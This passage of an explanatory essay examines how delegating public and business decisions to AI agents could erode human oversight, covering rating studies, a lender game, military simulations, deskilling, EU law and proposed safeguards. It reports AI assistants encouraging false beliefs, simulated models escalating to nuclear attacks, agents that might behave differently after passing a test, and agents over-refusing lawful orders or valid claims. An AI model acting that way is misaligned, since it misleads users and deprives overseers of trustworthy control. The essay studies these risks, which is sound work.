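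Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values. So people did object to some harm, mostly after they could see its consequences. A company that relied on ratings to find problems would miss the false beliefs and might train its model to encourage them. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged replies with potential for distortion.

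The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, since the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately. It provides evidence about individuals, but little direct evidence about whether an office would notice a bad criterion in its agent.

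### Why the people who notice may not act

A caseworker who spots a pattern of bad refusals usually can't retrain the agent or cancel the contract. Her managers can, but they may have less reason to. Green argues that promises of human oversight shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a Black man, the department disciplined the detective. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

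Managers who want to keep people in charge may also face competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose business to firms that delegate more to AI. A simple game shows how this could happen even if every firm would be better off with oversight.

Suppose two lenders, A and B, each earn $10 million a year while their staff review every loan decision. A lender that lets its agent decide alone saves $3 million in wages, but the agent's mistakes cost it $5 million in bad loans and compensation. If its rival still uses reviewers, its faster answers also win it $4 million of business from the rival. The table shows A's profit, then B's, in millions of dollars.

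| | B keeps its reviewers | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its reviewers | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A delegates | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 12 by delegating and 10 by keeping its own. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 6 by keeping its reviewers. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and each earns 8, although each would earn 10 if both kept their reviewers. Two lenders that watched each other closely might avoid this, just as two sellers can keep prices high by threatening a price war. That becomes harder with dozens of lenders.

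Regulation changes the outcome if it lowers each lender's profit from delegating by more than $2 million a year. A $10 million fine for unreviewed decisions is too small if the regulator catches one offender in ten, because the average cost is only $1 million. If it catches three in ten, the average cost is $3 million, and each lender earns more by keeping its reviewers, whatever the other does. But the rule must cover both lenders. If B operates from a country without the rule, A keeps its reviewers and earns $6 million while B earns $12 million.

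Existing law can increase what a lender saves by replacing its human reviewers with AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay taxes and social contributions for human workers and must follow wage and safety rules, while AI systems bring few such costs.

Competition doesn't always leave the firms worse off. If the agent's mistakes cost each lender $2 million instead of $5 million, both would earn $11 million after delegating, and neither would want to stop. Borrowers whom the agents wrongly refused might want them to stop, but the table includes those borrowers' losses only if the lenders have to pay for them.

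### When governments compete

Armies can face the same choice. If a rival's AI system selects targets in seconds, a general who waits for a person to approve each target may fear losing the war. No regulator can fine both sides, so each needs to know that the other is keeping any agreement to require human approval.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with nuclear arms control. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument exists for AI. A government could show inspectors a command system that waits for human approval, then remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors leave.

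Both sides might still have good reasons to want an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. Later work with 12 newer models also found catastrophic behaviour. Real military systems may behave differently, but the simulations give each government a reason to worry about its own system as well as its rival's. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may not be ready to accept limits but could begin by sharing information about their systems.

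### What going back would cost

A manager with the power to remove an agent still needs someone else to do the work. Suppose an office employs 100 caseworkers, and 10% leave each year. If it stops hiring when it starts using the agent, 59 will remain after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after twenty. Suppose also that each experienced caseworker can train one recruit every two years. Ignoring further departures, the office would need about four years to get back to 100 caseworkers from 35, and about eight from 12. If it waited until everyone had left, it would have nobody to train the recruits.

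The staff who remain may also lose practice. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who rely on AI could gradually become less able to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the fall.

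People may stop learning a skill before a machine can replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to handle benefits law in five years has little reason to specialise in it, and the resulting shortage of specialists gives offices another reason to use AI.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. Resuming was fairly easy because books and instructors still existed. Skill in judging a tenant's excuse may be harder to restore, since much of it comes from years of cases that nobody wrote down.

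Dependence on a supplier adds to the cost of reversing the change. An office that pays $1 million a year for an agent, and would need $10 million and four years to rebuild its staff, has little choice but to pay if the supplier triples its price. Competition from other suppliers limits such increases. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also warns that suppliers may favor features that bring in revenue over those that serve the public.

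Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that these losses could pass a point of no return. As crises take money and experts away from long-term work, institutions hand more decisions to AI and lose the ability to take them back. In his simulations, this happens within 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. But the model assumes a threshold below which institutions lack the resources to rebuild their abilities, and there is no data on whether that threshold exists or where it lies. These timelines are therefore illustrations of the argument, not forecasts.

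### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with much of this account. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly enough for people to adapt. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting organisations to change how they work. The first can happen quickly, while the last takes decades. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around the new machines.

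In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. A model that passes a law exam may still be of little use to a law firm. In high-stakes work, existing regulation and the consequences of mistakes slow adoption further. Institutions therefore have time to see early failures and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control without a technical breakthrough or drastic new policies. Besides having a person watch every decision, organisations can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it, audit its results and build in automatic shutdowns, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. They expect people to do less of the work themselves and more of the supervising.

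Competition can help too, because customers and regulators punish unsafe firms. In October 2023, a self-driving taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year. In the lenders' game, neither firm would delegate if the agent's mistakes cost that firm more than $7 million. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect assuming that mistakes will often be expensive enough to deter firms from delegating.

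Governments' actions so far mostly fit their account. In the United Arab Emirates and Albania, agents still mainly help staff and answer questions, despite the ambitious announcements. One official in *Fault Lines* rejected any use of AI, for now, in decisions that affect benefit payments. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms that reported using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and adoption has continued to grow in 2026. This is quick for a new business technology, but most firms had still not adopted it by late 2025.

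Individuals have adopted AI much faster than institutions. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, and research cited by Jones and colleagues found that 30% of messages to it concern paid work. A caseworker can ask a chatbot about a difficult claim years before her office has a policy on chatbots, and surveys of firms might not count her use.

Adoption figures count a firm that uses AI to summarise emails the same as one that lets an agent refuse loans. A better measure would be the share of decisions that agents make without review, but few governments or firms publish it. Even if that share is small on average, it could be very high in one important office. A single bad system at a national benefits agency can affect claimants across the country, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

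The two authors still hold their view. In a companion essay from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they criticised readers who had adopted it because GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product is little evidence of how AI will develop. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they also co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This gives careful organisations a reason to adopt agents slowly. But an office that chose an agent for its high average accuracy might not discover that it was unreliable until after the office's reviewers had left.

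*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring far larger changes than earlier technologies did. The disagreement depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but a capable agent could rewrite an office's software, retrain its staff and draft its new procedures. If agents become good at this, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to the pace of change. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case that governments are slow to hand over decisions than that people supervise those decisions well afterwards.

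### Lost influence and influence that people can't regain

Widespread delegation to AI agents wouldn't prove that people had permanently lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to restore it. People who delegate may still be able to overrule the agents, replace them or change the institutions that use them.

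People can regain political power decades after losing it. Most Black citizens in the American South lost the vote around 1900 and regained it only after 1965, partly because they could still organise, southern businesses still needed their labour and custom, and people elsewhere in the country could press Congress to act. An observer in 1930, after several decades of exclusion, might have wrongly concluded that it was permanent. If AI made people economically unimportant everywhere at once, they would have fewer of these ways to regain power.

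The strongest evidence that people couldn't regain their influence would be serious attempts that failed. Suppose voters elect a government that promises to return decisions about benefit claims to people. It passes the law and provides the money, but the agents keep deciding claims because nobody else can do the work, or because automated firms can block the change. Bad planning might explain one such failure, but it would be much harder to explain similar failures in several countries with different suppliers and governments that way. If a government never tried to go back, that would show it lacked the will, but not whether it was able to.

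Offices could look for early signs of dependence on their AI agents by switching them off for a week each year. If staff could handle 80% of normal claims in the first test, 50% in the third and 20% in the fifth, the office would be losing its ability to work without the agents, even if nobody yet wanted to.

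## Which rules and designs could keep decisions tied to human values?

Switching an office's agents off for a week each year would show how much the office depends on them, but it wouldn't help a tenant whose claim an agent has wrongly refused. She needs reasons she can check and a person with the power to change the decision. Other remedies apply before a decision is made, by changing the criteria an agent uses or limiting the orders it will carry out. Each remedy addresses only some kinds of divergence from human values.

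| Remedy | What it could correct | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, and an appeal to a person | Wrong decisions in single cases, including missing exceptions | Claimants who never appeal, and rules that are harsh but lawful |
| Training on choices that members of the public make | Preferences that nobody chose | A badly chosen score, or a ministry that wants harsh decisions |
| Agents that refuse unlawful orders | A principal who uses an agent to break the law | Harm that the law permits |
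| A second model, and staff who still decide some claims | Errors that one model repeats, and dependence on its supplier | Errors that the models and the staff share |
| Published measures of outcomes | A narrow score, such as files closed per week | Whatever nobody measures |

### What European law requires

Reasons and appeals have the most legal support, much of it European. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law allows. Under the first two, a person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that allows automated decisions must include suitable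 safeguards, but a government that wants to automate decisions about benefits usually drafts that law itself.

Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an office seems able to escape it by having a person sign off. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI housing agent's recommendation could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. A tenant would have trouble proving this, because only the office knows how often caseworkers follow the recommendations.

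The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, hiring, credit and justice. Developers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and build the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. An office using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and public bodies must assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it.

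The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses above. The new date is fixed regardless of whether technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the obligations themselves have not changed.

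A system in use before that date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This gives a bank a reason to install its lending agent early. People could also dispute whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant change. Under a separate rule, the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The Omnibus didn't postpone this article, but it did postpone the high-risk classification on which the right depends, so people probably can't rely on the right before December 2027. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under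 AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or wrong decisions without such explanations.

These laws mostly apply to single decisions, so they fit badly with agents that work in many steps. When the housing agent requests a statement that the landlord never sends, and then lets the file lapse, the tenant gets no allowance because of that request. But nobody has refused her claim, so the office could argue that there is no decision to explain or contest.

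AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article 6(3) further narrows the right to an explanation. It exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare a decision, unless they profile people. A supplier might describe its agent as a set of tools for collecting documents, summarising them and ordering the queue, even if together they largely settle each claim. The European Commission's draft guidance is sensible on this point. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, a system's actual influence on employment decisions matters, so having a human formally make the final decision won't necessarily keep a hiring tool out of the high-risk class.

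Outside the EU, the most important treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to give people enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their human rights, and an effective way to complain. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and binds only the states that ratify it. Those states have wide freedom over how to apply it to private companies, so it may not cover a landlord's letting agent, although it clearly covers a benefits office.

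### Taking criteria from the public

Developers could also try to change an agent's criteria before it decides anything. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, people chosen by lottery discuss a public question. In the simulation, the language model Llama 3.3 70B played all the citizens, using profiles based on American census data, including age, job, income and ethnicity, with a party affiliation drawn from surveys of each state.

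Ten simulated citizens voted on each question, such as which of two outcomes was more valuable, after a discussion of two turns. In each turn, one randomly chosen citizen gave an opinion of one to three sentences, so at least eight of the ten didn't speak before the vote.

The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the share of votes for each option. If p is the share of citizens who chose A and q is the model's probability of answering A, training tries to minimise

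−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q equals p. With seven votes out of ten for A, it is 0.61 if the model answers A 70% of the time, and 1.19 if it does so 98% of the time. Training with this penalty preserves the split, whereas training on ratings can turn a modest majority into a near-certain answer. But the split is a poor guide to individual cases, because an agent that copied it would be strict with seven tenants and lenient with three others in the same position.

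Before training, the small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 41.7% of 3,187 test questions, less than the 50% expected by chance. After training, it agreed on 79.6%, and its political slant had visibly shrunk. The test questions were new but probably similar to the training questions, because Mazeika and colleagues built all 15,932 questions from only 373 outcomes, each of which appeared in about 85 questions on average. The test therefore mostly shows that the model could compare familiar outcomes in new pairs.

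The researchers chose the traits of this assembly's simulated citizens and the questions to ask them, and another model predicted how such people would think. Retraining may therefore have replaced one model's preferences with another's. Nobody elected the assembly or drew it by lot, and an office in Rotterdam would have no reason to adopt the values of simulated Americans.

Consulting real people solves part of this problem. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the principles they supported showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well at other tasks. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries, compared their views with its written rules for models, and changed some of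 the rules. But OpenAI decided which changes to accept. A public body could instead choose the participants by lottery, let them set some of the questions, and promise to publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

Retraining may also change a model's answers without changing its conduct. The assembly experiment measured only choices between A and B. A preference for one outcome doesn't seem to make models work harder for it, but it could still affect which of two families gets a flat. To find out, researchers would have to give the model the same housing files before and after retraining and compare its decisions. Even a fairer ranking of outcomes would do little good if the manager still scored the agent on how many files it closed.

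### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Retraining an agent on public values won't stop a ministry that wants it to act against the public. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that an agent should serve its principal only within the law, refusing both unlawful orders and unlawful ways of carrying out lawful ones. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them.

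Officials may obey the law because they fear prison, disgrace or a parliamentary inquiry, and some refuse orders they think are wrong. An AI agent has no such fears, and suing a government afterwards is often difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents tested before a government puts them into sensitive posts, with a minimum score for obeying the law. They are much less sure what the law should require of private firms, because requiring prior approval could hold back innovation and personal freedom. Courts could also cancel contracts that a law-breaking agent had tricked someone into signing, and government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate.

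Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. Current models can read the law itself, look up new rulings and ask a lawyer about hard cases. The law also has advantages over a list of moral principles, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Elected legislatures write much of it, it is usually more precise, and courts can settle disagreements about it.

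Refusals would need to be very accurate, because most orders in an ordinary office are lawful. Suppose an agency gives its agents 100,000 instructions a year, 100 of them unlawful. The agents refuse 95 of the unlawful instructions, but they also refuse 1% of the lawful ones, which is 999. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and officials would soon demand a way to override them. An agent that refused only clear breaches of important laws, and sent doubtful orders to a lawyer, would cause less trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that requiring agents to obey every law could be too burdensome, since jaywalking matters far less than murder or a breach of the constitution.

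The workshop also raised the less obvious danger that an agent might break discrimination law while trying to prevent other crimes. For example, it might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women and refuse a man's request that it would grant to a woman.

### Who would interpret the law?

A law-following agent might have refused to send Robodebt's unlawful debt letters, but the department could have told it that government lawyers had approved the scheme. An agent that must accept its principal's reading of the law protects nobody from that principal. Letting the agent rely entirely on its own reading would give it, and in practice whoever trained it, the power to block government policy.

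O'Keefe and colleagues prefer, with reservations, an agent that predicts how a court would decide. American federal judges already do something similar when they have to apply state law on a point that the state's highest court hasn't settled. The prediction must exclude improper ways of winning, so an agent couldn't treat an order as lawful because it expected to hide the evidence, bribe a judge or obtain a pardon.

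Many rules that bind governments never reach a court, which makes it harder to predict how a judge would apply them. The imaginary ministry's instruction to refuse claimants who seem unlikely to appeal would probably never be tested, because it targets people who won't sue. An agent could still try to predict how a judge would rule if one of them did, but it would have few earlier cases to learn from. It could instead send such orders to an ombudsman outside the ministry and wait for an answer. A person would then still interpret the rules, though this would cause some delay.

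Some judges also stick closely to a law's text, while others give more weight to its purpose. The tenant who had been in intensive care reported her new rent too late according to the text, but a judge who considered the purpose of the deadline might excuse her. Developers have to build one approach into the agent or teach it when to use each. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Law-following design could therefore worsen the problem of missing exceptions if developers chose the strict approach.

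Some participants feared that giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from their developers. Others thought that an agent with duties would also need some rights, such as a right to appeal, before a court could fairly judge it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines technical limits as well as legal foundations. An agent could pass a test of lawful behaviour and then act differently once deployed.

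Even perfect obedience to the law would not prevent lawful neglect, such as cuts to schools, because the agents would have nothing to refuse.

### Reasons and appeals in the housing office

Most of these laws and proposals depend on how an office handles each file. A fluent explanation isn't enough, so the housing office could require each refusal to name the rule, the fact that breaks it and the document that proves the fact. A tenant who reads "your rent changed on 3 March and you reported it on 4 April" can check both dates.

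The office can also test whether the agent's stated reason determined its decision. If the agent refuses a claim and cites a missing landlord's letter, a caseworker can add a valid letter to a copy of the file and have the agent decide again. If it still refuses, the missing letter wasn't the whole reason.

An appeal should go to a person who reads the file before she sees the agent's argument, can accept new evidence and can order payment herself. If she can only send the case back to the agent, the tenant may get the same answer. When she allows an exception, such as for a tenant who reported late because of a stay in hospital, the office could publish it and add it to the agent's instructions. This is one of the better ways to recover exceptions that nobody listed in advance, and later tenants would benefit without having to appeal.

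A second model from another developer can cheaply check an AI agent's decisions. Different models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right, but a disagreement is a good reason for a person to review it.

Staff could also decide a random tenth of all claims without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep them in practice and help the manager find errors that appeals miss. If the agent refused 500 valid claims, the sample would include about 50 of them, and the manager could estimate the total from those. Staff make mistakes too, so someone would have to examine the cases where they and the agent differ.

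### What the safeguards would cost

Suppose the office receives 50,000 claims a year. Before it had an agent, 100 caseworkers each worked 1,600 hours a year and spent 3.2 hours on each claim. The agent now decides the claims and refuses a fifth of them. A fifth of the refused claimants appeal, and the two models disagree on 6% of all claims.

| Safeguard | Work each year | Hours | Full-time staff |
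|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks each refusal before it goes out | 10,000 refusals at 30 minutes | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| A person hears each appeal | 2,000 appeals at 4 hours | 8,000 | 5.0 |
| A person settles disagreements between models | 3,000 claims at 1 hour | 3,000 | 1.9 |
| Staff decide a random tenth of claims | 5,000 claims at 3.2 hours | 16,000 | 10.0 |
| An analyst publishes results | One full-time post | 1,600 | 1.0 |
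| Total | | 33,600 | 21.0 |

The office would still need only about a fifth of its former staff. If twice as many people appealed and each appeal took six hours, it would need 31 staff. The safeguards wouldn't delay payment for most successful claimants, because the office could pay them as soon as both models agreed. Refused claimants might wait a few extra days, but nobody would lose an allowance until a person had looked at the file.

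The random tenth takes almost half of the time, and a manager with a shrinking budget would probably cut it first. The damage would appear only years later, if the office had to manage without the agent. With 21 practised caseworkers, the office could at least handle urgent cases, such as tenants facing eviction, and begin training others.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely read or watched material that people create. Political measures could include AI's role in courts and policymaking, and the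 complexity of new laws, since citizens can't easily influence laws they don't understand.

The housing office could publish similar figures every year: the share of refusals that a caseworker changed, the share of appeals that succeeded, and the share of claims that staff could handle during a week without the agent. It could also report how often similar claimants got different answers. An auditor outside the office should choose some of the measures, because managers have little reason to publish measures that make them look bad.

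These measures are proxies too. If the government rewards offices for a high rate of human review, they can raise it by having caseworkers click through more files. The share of refusals that caseworkers change means little without a separate check on whether the agent's decisions were right. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to tell helpful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and at what point the loss becomes critical.

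### Useful protection or paperwork?

Safeguards also harm people when they keep a useful service from those who need it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus postponed this problem without fixing it. Suppose the housing agent would cut the wait for a decision from eight weeks to one. If legal duties delay its launch by a year, 50,000 claimants each wait seven weeks longer than necessary, and some may lose their homes.

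The delay could also prevent harm. If the agent would wrongly refuse 5% of 40,000 valid claims and the staff would wrongly refuse 3%, waiting a year spares 800 families a wrongful refusal. The office then has to judge how much worse it is for a family to get nothing than to wait. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff, the delay only does harm. The office could avoid much of this conflict by letting the agent approve claims from the start but leaving refusals to people until it has proved reliable.

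Duties can also become a formality. The AI Act originally required organisations to "ensure" that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The Omnibus reduced this to taking measures to support that understanding, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, which advises companies to keep training records and an internal policy as evidence. An office could have both even if none of its caseworkers had learned when to distrust its AI agent. Requiring a person to review every decision can become a formality too, since reviewers often defer to machines. A regulator would learn more by sending the office test claims with known answers than by reading its policy.

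Kulveit and colleagues expect most direct limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their argument supports safeguards that sacrifice little of what the agent saves, such as a human check on refusals. It also implies that safeguards requiring the least from governments and firms are the most likely to last. Keeping enough people able to do the work without AI requires more from them, so it is less likely to last.
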